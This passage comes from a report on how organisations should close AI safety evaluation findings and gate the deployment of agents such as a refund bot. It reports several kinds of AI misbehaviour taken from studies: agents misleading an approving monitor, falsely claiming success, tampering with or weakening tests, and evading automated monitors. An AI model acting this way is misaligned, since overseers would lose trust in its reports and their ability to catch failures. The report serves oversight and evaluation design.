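A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap. The evaluator then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalises a method that makes little progress on one benchmark. Closing 60%, 60% and 10% of three gaps gives a geometric mean of 33%, compared with an ordinary average of 43%. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following. The retailer similarly checks that a repaired refund agent still pays valid refunds.

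For each failure, the researchers hid one further benchmark from the agents. The top method did better than the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced the unwanted behaviour in nearly all of the simulated conversations the researchers used as a final audit.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. The cost difference is harder to dismiss, since an agent cost about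 $4 an hour to run and the researchers received $150 an hour.

The study supports letting AI systems make repairs when people have already built a good test, but it gives less support to letting them decide that a finding is resolved. A method can improve a model and still leave most of the failure in place. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the agents' normal set-up closed only 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap, so a finding about sycophancy might well have to stay open.

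The agents also sometimes cheated, and Chen and colleagues report that 39 of 1,601 attempts were flagged for it. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score, much as a remediation owner might rerun a closing test until it passed. In other attempts, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or tried to mislead the AI monitor that had to approve their code. None of these attempts became a reported result. But because AI systems did the flagging, some cheating may have gone undetected.

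Many findings have no benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that research on hard-to-supervise tasks can contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. People would then be confident in a solution that does not work, even if no agent had tried to deceive them. At the retailer, a script can detect an overpayment but can't settle whether the agent pressures upset customers into taking store credit, because sensible people would disagree about individual conversations.

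### What current tools allow

*AGENTSEC09-BP03 Implement continuous security validation with automated remediation*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends automating most of the steps between finding a security flaw in an AI agent and repairing it. A team runs security tests whenever it changes the agent's instructions, tools or permissions. Each finding goes to the team responsible, with a reproducible attack and a suggested fix, and the relevant tests run again after the repair. AWS claims that this cuts the time between discovering and resolving a finding from weeks to hours, but it offers no measurements and sells the testing product it recommends. The guidance doesn't specify who may close a finding.

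Coding tools have more explicit rules about approval. Approving a pull request is different from closing a finding, but it can have the same effect if merging the change automatically closes the linked issue. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the documentation of four coding agents as of August 2026.

| Tool | Rule on approving or merging | Default |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Cannot approve or merge its own pull request | On |
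| Cursor | Can approve a pull request up to a set risk level | Off, as Farrag and Saber infer |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Cannot merge a change that no person has approved, or approve its own, unless a person overrides the block | On within this mode |
| Devin | Human review recommended before merging | No block on merging |

GitHub also stops the user who assigned the task from giving the required approval, so that one person can't both direct the agent and approve its work.

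GitHub is loosening its rules on human approval. It used to require a person to click before automated workflows, including tests, could run on its coding agent's changes. That step delays test results, and administrators can now remove it, as GitHub explained in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). In September, GitHub announced a larger change in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Administrators may let this AI reviewer give an approval that counts towards the number a project requires. The setting is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and the approval lapses if anyone adds new code. The announcement does not address whether Copilot's reviewer may approve changes that Copilot's coding agent wrote. A retailer that treats copies of an agent as the same agent would need to settle that question before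 turning the feature on.

Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* has several safeguards against mistaken approvals. The approving agent won't approve a change if other AI reviewers report a problem that needs human review, and a pull request can't relax the approval policy that applies to it. But if one of those reviewers skipped the latest version or never started its check, the approving agent decides without that reviewer's findings. A retailer copying this design should treat a missing check as a reason to withhold approval. Cursor says the product doesn't replace a full code review.

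Automated approvals can also be poorly documented. Farrag and Saber found that GitHub's audit log shows that somebody submitted a review but not whether the review approved the change or what the reviewer assessed. If an AI system closes a finding, the tracker should record which system did so, which version it tested and which results it relied on.

### A tiered rule for closing findings

The strongest version of this view gives AI systems more authority where mistakes are easier to correct. Cursor's *assign pr reviewers*, a set of instructions for an approving agent, works on this principle. The agent approves very-low-risk changes, and low-risk ones unless something is unclear. It sends medium-risk changes to human reviewers, and it must never approve medium-high ones itself. For evaluation findings, the rule could work as follows:

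1. When a finding opens, an independent verifier sets its severity and writes the closing test.
2. For a low-severity finding, a deterministic test decides. If the refund agent writes dates in the wrong format, a script checks the format on the repaired version, and the tracker closes the finding when the script passes.
3. For a medium finding, a different AI model runs new trials and recommends whether to close. If the agent had been wrongly denying refunds on gifts, this model would write new gift-refund requests, compare the answers with the retailer's policy, and attach the transcripts. The tracker acts on the recommendation.
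4. People retest a random sample of the findings closed in these two ways.
5. For a critical or high finding, AI systems may gather evidence, but an independent person decides whether to close.

A low-severity finding without a deterministic test takes the medium route. As under the strict view, the agent that made the repair may not set the severity or change the test. It also may not choose the verifying model. In Cursor's product, the agent that approves a change can also score its risk, so one mistaken score can let the change skip human review. The rule avoids this by having someone else set the severity first.

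### What a random sample can miss

People can sample automated closures in the same way as human ones. If a fraction q of the closures are bad, and people retest k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one bad closure is about

1 − (1 − q)^k.

If 5% of closures are bad, a random sample of 90 retests has a 99% chance (1 − 0.95^90) of including at least one of them. Ninety retests are enough whether AI systems closed 1,000 findings or 10,000, which is why sampling appeals to people who are short of reviewers.

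The calculation assumes that a retest always exposes a bad closure. If people recognise only 60% of the bad closures they retest, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 94%, and it takes 152 retests to get back to 99%. Even if 90 sampled closures are all good, we can only be 99% confident that the bad rate is below about 5%, which could still mean nearly 50 bad closures in 1,000.

If one closure in 1,000 is bad, however, a sample of 90 has only a 9% chance of including it. With 10,000 closures, the chance is 0.9%. The retest also happens after the closure, so the faulty version may already be in service by then. The retailer can apologise and pay a refund it wrongly denied, but it can't recover customers' payment details after an agent has revealed them.

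If a sampled closure turns out to be bad, the retailer should reopen it, stop closing findings of that kind automatically, and retest those already closed. It should also sample each kind of finding separately. If only 20 of 1,000 closures concern prompt injection, an overall sample of 90 will include about two of them, too few to tell whether the verifying model handles prompt injection badly.

Even if people retest every critical and high finding, AI systems can still save them most of the work. If 50 of 1,000 findings are critical or high, people retest those 50 and a sample of 90 others, 140 in all. The saving shrinks as the share of serious findings grows. With a backlog like Project Glasswing's, which has more than ten thousand high and critical vulnerabilities, people would have to retest every one of those under the tiered rule.

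## How reliable agents' reports and AI checkers are

How much to rely on AI systems to close findings depends on how often they are wrong about whether work is finished. An agent can misreport its own work, and an AI checker can accept bad work or reject good work. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because they leave detailed records that researchers can compare with the agents' claims.

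### What agents report about their own work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. They obtained 435 usable work reports, at most one per session. They checked each report against the record of what the agent had done up to that point, and called a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or did not support it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57.

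To see what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers classified a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported.

| Type of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent said its fix ensured that database tables existed, but the fix discarded every command that would have created them |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
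| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | An agent presented an untested guess about silent audio as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent cited a health check of the old version as proof that the new one was running |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two types. They cover only errors that a user noticed, so errors that are hard to notice may be more common than the table suggests.

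Many of the false claims came from agents that had done real work. In one case, an agent tested a plugin against a mock, a stand-in for the real service, and the test passed. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. The retailer could make the same mistake by relying on trials with a simulated refund tool, because its refund agent could pass every trial and then overpay through the real tool.

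The 37.24% figure comes from public projects whose developers chose to publish their sessions, and company teams may see a different rate. One author labelled the reports and another verified the labels. Some claims could not be resolved for lack of evidence, so the true share in the sample could be higher.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. GPT-5.4 searched the sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Of the 16,118 episodes that passed a second check, 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work. This is a share of developers' objections, not of sessions, so it isn't comparable with the 37.24%. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of the episodes to be genuine. But the method can't detect a false report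 that the developer believed, which is the kind most likely to get a finding closed by mistake.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of episodes that involved misreporting rose, but the number of episodes per user message fell, so agents did not necessarily misreport more often. Command-line sessions also became more common over the period, and the share was higher in them (26.66%) than in code editors (20.36%). When Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

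These two studies are not independent, because both use SWE-chat and Yang and colleagues took their 339 claims from episodes that Tang and colleagues had identified. Claude models produced about 95% of the SWE-chat responses that Tang and colleagues annotated, so the results may not apply to other developers' models.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) provides separate evidence from a setting closer to the refund agent's. In the tau2-bench benchmark, agents handle simulated customer-service requests, and a program checks whether they made the right changes. The paper examined 9,876 runs by models from eight families. Where only the agent could make changes, it claimed success in 45–48% of the runs it failed. In a telecom setting where the simulated customer could also make changes, the rate was 3%. On AppWorld, a second benchmark, the rate was 75.8% among coding agents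 that explicitly assessed their own work. These rates vary too much for the retailer to rely on a published one, so it has to measure its own agent's.

Submitting work is also a poor sign that the work is right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) presents data in which one model submitted an answer in every trial but solved only 44% of them, according to an external test. Jarmak recommends that an agent's own report move a task no further than "outcome ready", which corresponds to "pending verification" for a finding.

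### Reviewing a plan and checking a result

An obvious remedy is to ask the agent to review its work before closing. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) tested this with Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. The model planned how to take on a new vendor, a task with six obligations, and then reviewed its plan against a general checklist. The revised plan was correct in all three runs.

Salas then supplied claims that all six obligations were complete, although the one for a data-processing agreement lacked the required evidence. Without an outside check, the workflow closed the task in all three runs. The task stayed open in all three runs with MATRIX, a layer of ordinary software that compares the receipt for each obligation with the evidence that obligation requires. In a follow-up that allowed one retry, MATRIX kept the failed receipt on record, requested the missing evidence, checked it,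 and then closed the task.

Salas's experiment shows that a good review of a plan is no evidence about the result. The refund agent could correctly list every test its repair needs to pass even if the repair had passed none of them. The experiment does not measure how often agents close tasks without evidence, because Salas planted the unsupported claim and set up the unchecked workflow to accept whatever the agent claimed. The three runs also used the same scenario.

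Other MATRIX experiments examined related problems:

- **Relying on the wrong document.** Over 15 runs, an agent that looked up company policies always chose the right action, but in six it cited documents that did not apply. A MATRIX version that adjudicated the documents when the model flagged a need made no such errors, while one that did so every time made two.
- **A change of policy.** When a privacy rule changed partway through, MATRIX repeated only the affected task, three repeats over three runs. Starting again each time took 18. The retailer could similarly record what each closure depends on, so that it knows which findings to retest after a change.
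- **Missing documents.** In 12 runs where a required type of policy was missing, Phi-4 never proposed referring the case to someone else. A simple completeness rule forced a referral in all 12, and raised no false alarms in 120 runs with complete documents.

The completeness rule did very well on cases that Salas had written. Salas then applied a rule of this kind to 30 packets of documents that AI agents had prepared in separate contexts. Other AI agents judged 23 of the packets incomplete and seven complete. The rule blocked all 30, so it did no better than a rule that rejects everything. After a repair, Salas tested the rule on a larger set that included packets already used in development. It blocked all 20 incomplete packets but passed only three of the 20 complete ones.

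A deterministic test can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose the retailer's script accepts only dates written as 07/10/2026, while its style guide also allows "7 October 2026". The script would reject every good repair that used the second format. Before relying on a script to close findings, the retailer should try it on repairs it knows to be good and on repairs it knows to be bad. Someone who did not write the script should supply these cases.

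### Why some AI checkers work and others fail

Yang and colleagues also built an AI checker, FaithDetector, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the checkable claims in an agent's report and compares each with the agent's earlier records. The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims they had labelled faithful or unfaithful. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

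FaithDetector achieved a macro-F1 of 93.06%, against 80.42% for the simple request. This measure combines precision, the share of a checker's alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real problems that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On unfaithful claims, FaithDetector had a precision of 90.93% and a recall of 86.98%, which gives an F1 of 88.91%. On faithful claims, its F1 was 97.21%. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, so it weights both classes equally even though about 79% of the claims were faithful. A checker that approved every claim would be right about 79% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 44%.

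Working back from the percentages gives 484 unfaithful claims, of which FaithDetector caught 421 and missed 63. It also raised 42 false alarms. The 63 misses matter most for closing findings, since any of them could be a false claim that a repair worked.

Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) got a very different result in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* They studied AI agents that change computer network settings. After a change, their system collects evidence that the network now works as intended, and an AI verifier assesses it.

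The researchers took six sound dossiers and made four altered copies of each. The first copy contained an outdated snapshot, the second the output of a command that nobody had authorised as evidence, the third an observation that a later one contradicted, and the fourth a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a device. Two verifiers, running on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, read every dossier three times. Both accepted every dossier, sound or altered, each time. A rule-based checker rejected all 24 altered dossiers and accepted the six sound ones, but the researchers had written it to detect exactly those four defects.

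The table puts these results beside the MATRIX transfer test. The counts for GPT-6 Astra follow from the published percentages.

| Checker | What it checked | Bad items caught | Good items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | Claims in agents' reports | 421 of 484 | 1,830 of 1,872 |
| GPT-6 Astra with a simple request | The same claims | 289 of 484 | 1,794 of 1,872 |
| Each of the two smaller verifiers | Network dossiers | 0 of 24 | 6 of 6 |
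| Rules for four known defects | The same dossiers | 24 of 24 | 6 of 6 |
| MATRIX completeness rule | New document packets | 23 of 23 | 0 of 7 |

FaithDetector used a stronger model than the network study's verifiers, gave it instructions tailored to common kinds of false claim, and checked for different defects. Which difference mattered most can't be determined from the studies. The procedure does matter, since the same model caught 87% of unfaithful claims with FaithDetector and 60% with the simple request.

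Advani found that AI judges relied on cues such as confident closing language when they should have checked what had changed in the database. Advani tested five judges with five styles of instruction on the customer-service runs and measured their AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen run without one. Guessing scores 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65. On AppWorld, the judges scored 0.54.

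Simple classifiers that only count words did better, with scores of 0.83 and 0.95. When flagging the same number of runs, they caught four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. But they need labelled examples from each setting, and they may stop working if agents start to phrase their claims differently. Advani reasonably recommends using them to choose which runs to examine.

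A verifier should get the original records, because a summary can leave out evidence the verifier needs. In another MATRIX experiment, a model had to recover the effects of two corrections from a long history. It succeeded in all 120 runs when given the structured record, but in just eight when given a summary written by a model. A later MATRIX test that required less compression found no difference, so summaries don't always cause this much damage.

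Ordinary code should check whatever has an exact answer. In another test, Zhang and colleagues tried checkers on 27 dossiers in which the evidence came from the wrong router, replaced another record, or predated a fault. A checker that only read the content accepted all 27, while code that checked the source and time of each record rejected all 27. Adding an AI verifier to that code did not change the results. For the refund finding, code should confirm that the transcripts come from the repaired version and that each has a matching entry in the refund tool's log. An AI verifier can then assess questions without an exact answer, such as whether the agent misled a customer about the refund policy.

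### Models that judge their own work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge their own work more leniently. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated actions such as code changes. Sometimes a model rated an action in a new conversation, where it was presented as coming from the user. Other times, the model rated the action in the same conversation, just after producing it, or in a conversation where the action appeared as its own earlier reply.

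Models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. When they rated code changes, their AUROC for telling correct from incorrect work was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated its own previous reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in one reply. Ratings rose more for incorrect code than for correct code. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a change made by following a malicious instruction hidden in the code. Letting models reason more did not consistently help.

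Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so the bias seems to come from the preceding conversation. The retailer can easily remedy this by starting a new conversation for each check. Sion and April's same-model verifier, which did better than the builder, also ran in a new conversation.

A new conversation doesn't remove errors that two copies of a model share. Khullar and colleagues cite 2025 work by Spiliopoulou and others, which found that models prefer the output of related models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post, raises the same concern about Anthropic's evaluations, because many of the evaluators came from the same model family as the model under test and their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The post doesn't measure how much this affected the results. The newest model in Khullar and colleagues' study was GPT-5, from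 August 2025, so the size of the bias may differ in current models.

The bias was weaker when models rated work by other models or people, even if the conversation presented that work as their own. A team that tests its verifier on a fixed set of old examples may therefore overestimate how well it will work in practice. The retailer should test its verifier in the same setup it will use for real findings.

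People buying an agent will often struggle to find out whether its checker is independent. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public documents about AI agents: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation. Only four clearly described an independent validator. Another 36 partly described one, 20 were unclear, two showed that there was none, and the question did not apply to one. Shi and DiFranzo did not automatically count a second call to the same model as independent.

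One person did the coding, and some of the systems may have had checks that the documents didn't mention, so the review doesn't estimate how many agents lack an independent validator. But it gives the retailer a reason to ask a supplier about who checks the agent's work, what evidence the checker sees, and whether a failed check stops anything.

### When an agent can change its own tests

An agent can also pass a test by cheating. *TDFlow* (2025), a study of agents that write code to satisfy tests, lists several ways to do this. The agent can rewrite a test so that it no longer requires the intended behaviour, disable it, or change the settings so that fewer tests run. It can also write code that behaves differently when a test is running. For example, the refund agent could obey the $200 limit only for customers whose names appear in the test set.

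Agents often edit tests for good reasons, so an edit alone is weak evidence of tampering. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four coding agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, which was expected because the task asked for new tests. A narrower screen for tampering found 101 removed assertions, the lines that state what a test requires. Some of those removals may also have been legitimate, for instance because the required behaviour had changed.

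In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), coding agents changed test files in 472 of 1,259 fixes for performance problems, and only three of the 472 removed tests. But counting removals misses some of the risk. Most of the test files that OpenAI's Codex changed were regenerated "golden files", which store the output that a test expects. Regenerating a golden file is normal after an intended change, but it also makes the test accept the program's new output, even if that output is wrong.

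New tests can be weak too. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents added mocks in 36% of their commits that touched tests, compared with 26% for other developers. Mocks are useful when the real service is slow or expensive, but a test that relies on one can pass while the real system fails, as happened with the plugin in Yang and colleagues' study.

None of these studies shows how often agents weaken tests on purpose. They do support letting the agent add its own tests while locking the closing test, along with the stored answers it uses and the settings that control whether it runs.

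The same problem can arise with the software that evaluates a model. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post, quotes the section on evaluation integrity under time pressure in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. According to the post, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations and acknowledged the risk that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities".

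This is not evidence that the model did so. A model may be the quickest way to fix a broken test harness, but the fix needs a check that doesn't depend on the model. The retailer could keep the original, faulty version of its refund agent and test it after every repair to the harness. If the faulty version passes, the harness has stopped detecting the failure.

The system card's list of corrections also shows that checks for cheating miss cases. After publication, Anthropic improved its cheating-detection software and found 3 more cases in one benchmark, and 3 and 11 more in two versions of another. The largest correction lowered a score by only 0.24 percentage points. A few missed cases hardly affect an average over many questions, but a single one could be enough for a critical finding to be closed wrongly.

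### Error, reward and concealment

Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or fail to support it, whatever the reason, so unfaithful claims are not necessarily lies. The agent that miscounted pending tasks had created the new files correctly but got the total wrong. This looks like an honest error, as do many cases where an agent ran a real test and concluded too much from it.

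Training may also reward agents for appearing to have finished the task. Tang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that current training may favour working code and answers that sound complete because honest reporting is harder to measure. In a related case described by Yang and colleagues, a model trained to predict the output of software tools learned to add assurances of success. AI judges gave it higher scores, although its predictions were no more accurate. This case shows that a reward can produce false assurances, but it does not show that one produced those in SWE-chat.

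Deliberate concealment is a stronger claim because it requires evidence that the agent had information showing the work was unfinished and acted to keep others from finding out. Logs often don't show this, and Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of about 48% of the misreporting episodes. Some of Chen and colleagues' research agents did try to mislead the AI monitor that approved their code, which is better evidence of deception than a false report that work is done. In a test of what the model could do, Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without being noticed by automated monitors, but judged that the results did not affect its decision to deploy the model.

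The three causes need different remedies. Comparing claims with records catches many honest errors. If the cause is reward, people should avoid training or adjusting the agent to reduce the number of problems the checker flags, because the agent may simply learn to get past the checker. Yang and colleagues give the same warning about FaithDetector. If the cause is concealment, the retailer needs records that the agent can't edit and tests that it hasn't seen.

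If the refund agent falsely claims to have passed the closing test, the original finding stays open whatever the cause, and the retailer should open a second finding about the false claim. The second finding's severity should depend on what could happen if people believed such reports. Evidence of concealment would raise it, because the agent might then hide other failures. In its own risk assessments, Anthropic excludes honest mistakes from the threat it considers, but includes misaligned actions whether or not the model intends to increase the risk.

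### Checks for each severity

None of these studies tested AI systems closing findings from safety evaluations, so applying them to the retailer's tracker takes some judgement. They give no support for using the evaluated agent's own report to close any finding. For other checks, they support the tiered rule at the lower levels and the strict view at the higher ones.

| Severity | Check that the evidence supports |
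|---|---|
| Low | A deterministic test that has accepted known good repairs and rejected known bad ones |
| Medium | Exact rules first, then an AI verifier in a new conversation with the original records, and a random sample retested by people |
| High | An independent person, using new trials and the tool's own logs, with AI checkers raising alarms |
| Critical | The same as for high, plus a run of the old faulty version to confirm that the test still detects the failure |

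Whether a verifier should close medium findings depends on the verifier. Suppose that 20 of 100 repairs are bad, and that the verifier's error rates on repairs match FaithDetector's on claims. It would close about 81 findings, two or three of them (roughly 3%) bad. That may be tolerable when the worst result is a denied gift refund that staff can correct. A random sample of 90 such closures would also have about a 95% chance of including a bad one. If the verifier accepted everything, as the two in the network study did, 20% of the closures would be bad.

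The retailer should therefore test a verifier on a mix of known bad and good repairs before letting it close medium findings. If the verifier catches 29 bad repairs out of 29, the retailer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of bad repairs of that kind. A verifier that missed 13%, like FaithDetector, would catch all 29 only about 2% of the time. If the retailer can't find a good enough verifier, it can still use one to sort the queue and have people make the decisions.

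For high and critical findings, even a 13% miss rate is too high, because one bad closure can release an agent that causes serious harm. The retailer can still use AI checkers by letting their alarms keep such a finding open until a person has looked into it, without letting their approvals close one. Similarly, the AI verifier in Zhang and colleagues' system can stop a change from counting as complete, but its approval can't override a failed rule.

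## The view that critical and high failures must block deployment

While the refund finding is open, the retailer has to decide whether customers may use the agent. One view is that any open critical or high finding should block deployment automatically, and that the people who want to launch should not get to weigh it against the benefits.

One argument for an automatic block is that people can agree on a sensible rule more easily before the tests than after them. Before the tests, nobody at the retailer knows whether a strict rule will hold up the launch. After the tests, with a launch set for Friday and three overpayments in 200 trials, people will argue for going ahead because the testers were unusually persistent, 1.5% is a low rate, and the engineer expects to have a repair next week. All of this may be true, but hardly anyone would have included an exception for persistent testers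 when writing the rule.

Researchers face the same temptation. In a small study, *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) compared ways of using AI to review code on eight cases with planted defects, with three runs per case. Two comparisons had p-values of 0.017 and 0.019 when all 24 runs were treated as independent, but runs on the same case tend to agree. When Kwon treated each case as one unit, the p-values rose to 0.0625 and 0.109, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and Kwon claimed no difference. A researcher who chose the analysis after seeing the results could have reported both differences as significant. The temptation is probably stronger for the retailer, which has a launch at stake rather than a paper.

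### Averages that hide a severe failure

The other argument for a block is that good results elsewhere don't make a severe failure less severe. Some gates only count failures, regardless of severity. The gate in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) approves agents that pass at least 95% of their simulated trials, sends those between 80% and 95% to a person for review, and rejects the rest. The refund agent, at 98.5%, would pass, as it would under Microsoft's threshold. An agent whose few failures each revealed somebody's payment details would also pass.

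*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) works through a more elaborate case, in which a fictitious firm wants to use Microsoft 365 Copilot and an agent that answers questions about company policy. Seven tests feed two branches, one for data protection and one for interaction with users. Each branch and the whole system should score at least 0.80.

- Data protection: 0.35 × 0.78 + 0.35 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90 ≈ 0.85
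- User interaction: 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.77
- Whole system: 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.77 = 0.818

The 0.70 comes from a red-team test in which an automated attacker got the agent to follow injected instructions in three of ten attempts. That failure lowers its branch's score below 0.80, but the system still passes at 81.8%, with the status "Green with Exceptions".

The system could have done much worse against attacks and still passed. If the data-protection tests had all scored 1.0, it would have passed even with 84% of the attacks succeeding, although well-labelled files don't stop an attacker from taking over the agent.

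Lupo and colleagues recognise that aggregation can mask a local failure, so they keep the failed branch on the record and require a repair. This is better than hiding the failure, but the firm can still deploy before the repair is made, which supporters of a block want to prevent.

Changing the average only partly helps. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* scores evaluation, context, compliance and governance out of 100 and takes their geometric mean. An agent that scores 95 on three of these and 40 on the fourth gets 76.5, compared with an ordinary average of 81.25. The weak score counts for more but can still disappear into a respectable total. The paper therefore adds a cap:

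final score = min(geometric mean, cap).

Any of the paper's hard blocks caps the score just below the minimum for release. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends separate gates for known failures, adversarial tests and limited live use for much the same reason. An agent may do well on average and still fail under rare conditions that its developers could have foreseen.

### The gate as an algorithm

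A deployment gate needs five inputs: the exact version, the intended use, the open findings, any missing required tests, and the valid exceptions. The intended use matters because the same agent can be safe for one job and dangerous for another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly calls for release criteria that depend on an agent's autonomy, its capabilities, and the sensitivity of its setting.

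The gate's five possible outputs come from Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system.

| Output | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Deploy | The version may go into the intended use |
| Restrict | Only a narrower use may go ahead, under stated conditions and for a limited time |
| Escalate | A higher authority must decide, and until then nobody may go beyond what is already authorised |
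| Remediate | The team must repair the fault and get an independent retest before any wider use |
| Stop | The organisation must withdraw the system or the affected capability |

The following procedure turns the inputs into an output. It ends at the first step that gives one.

1. Count a test result, closure or exception only if it applies to this version and this use. A finding from an earlier version stays open until its closing test passes on this one.
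2. List the blockers, which are all open critical and high findings and all required tests without a valid result.
3. Remove any blocker that a valid exception covers.
4. If no blockers remain, *deploy*, or *restrict* if an exception sets conditions.
5. If tested controls outside the model would keep every remaining failure from reaching anyone in some narrower use, *restrict* to that use.
6. If the version is already in the intended use and an open finding is among the blockers, *stop*.
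7. If someone has appealed against a blocker or requested an exception, *escalate*.
8. Otherwise, *remediate*.

Suppose the retailer wants a new version of the agent to handle refunds for all customers. The new version has four open findings and one test that nobody ran.

| Item | Severity | Blocks deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reveals customers' saved payment details | Critical | Yes |
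| It overpays anyone who finds the right wording | High | Yes |
| It denies valid refunds on gifts | Medium | No |
| It writes dates in the wrong format | Low | No |
| Nobody has tested whether it can exceed $200 through store credit | Unknown | Yes |

There are three blockers and no exceptions. No narrower use is ready, the version isn't in service, and nobody has appealed, so the gate reaches step 8 and returns *remediate*.

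If this version were already handling refunds, the output would be *stop*. If it were not in service and the head of refunds appealed the high rating, the output would be *escalate*, and the launch would still have to wait.

The retailer could also remove the agent's access to refunds, store credit and customer records, and use it only to answer questions about policy. If a tester confirmed that the agent could not get around the change, the gate would return *restrict*. Permissions are part of the version, so the restricted agent would need its own run through the gate. Once the retailer has closed the critical and high findings and the store-credit test has passed, the full agent can launch with the other two findings still open, but their deadlines still apply.

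### Tests that never ran

The store-credit test blocks release because nobody knows what it would show. Other designs are more lenient. *AgentAssay* (2026) sends inconclusive results to a person because teams may accept them with human oversight. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a gate for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, marks a case without usable measurements as "not evaluable", and one such case sends an otherwise acceptable release to manual review. That seems reasonable for a missing test of tone, but if the missing test could reveal a critical or high failure, a reviewer under launch pressure has no more information than the gate did.

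Software can also count a missing test as a pass. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that GitHub treats a required check as satisfied when its status is "skipped" or "neutral", so a check must fail outright when evidence is missing. The paper's gate sits outside the agent and checks who signed the evidence, whether the evidence concerns the right result, and whether anyone has altered the logs. It blocks if any of these checks fails.

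Unconfirmed failures raise a similar problem. In a finance example from *EIO-Agents*, an agent had eight findings rated high or critical, but the evidence proved only one of them. That one triggered the rule that blocks on high findings. The other seven, all suspected high failures, would not have triggered it by themselves, even though two had recurred intermittently. Requiring proof avoids blocking on false alarms, but an unproven high failure should then count as a test without a valid result, so that someone has to find out whether it is real.

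### Ranking severity before counting safeguards

Four questions help to rank a finding's severity.

| Question | Overpayments | Revealed payment details |
|---|---|---|
| Harm: how bad is one case? | The retailer loses some money | A customer may become a victim of fraud |
| Reach: how many cases could follow? | Many, once a wording spreads | One for every customer on file |
| Reversibility: can anyone undo it? | Partly, by reclaiming payments | No |
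| Exposure: who can trigger it? | Anyone with access to the chat | Anyone with access to the chat |
| Severity | High | Critical |

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) separates the top two tiers of deployment risk by reversibility. Critical means irreversible harm, and high means significant harm that people can recover from. Srivastava applies the strictest rules to any consequence that is severe or irreversible.

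Careful people can still disagree about severity. In Srivastava's invented example of a refund agent, an unauthorised refund is only a moderate harm and doesn't trigger the strictest rules, but disclosing another customer's account does, because nobody can undo it. The retailer rates overpayments as high because one wording could spread to thousands of customers. A shop with a daily limit on total refunds might reasonably rate them medium, provided the limit was part of the use under assessment and not added afterwards to get the finding through.

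That condition matters because severity should describe what the failure could do if the safeguards didn't work. Srivastava separates the expected loss from a failure into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average size of the harm.

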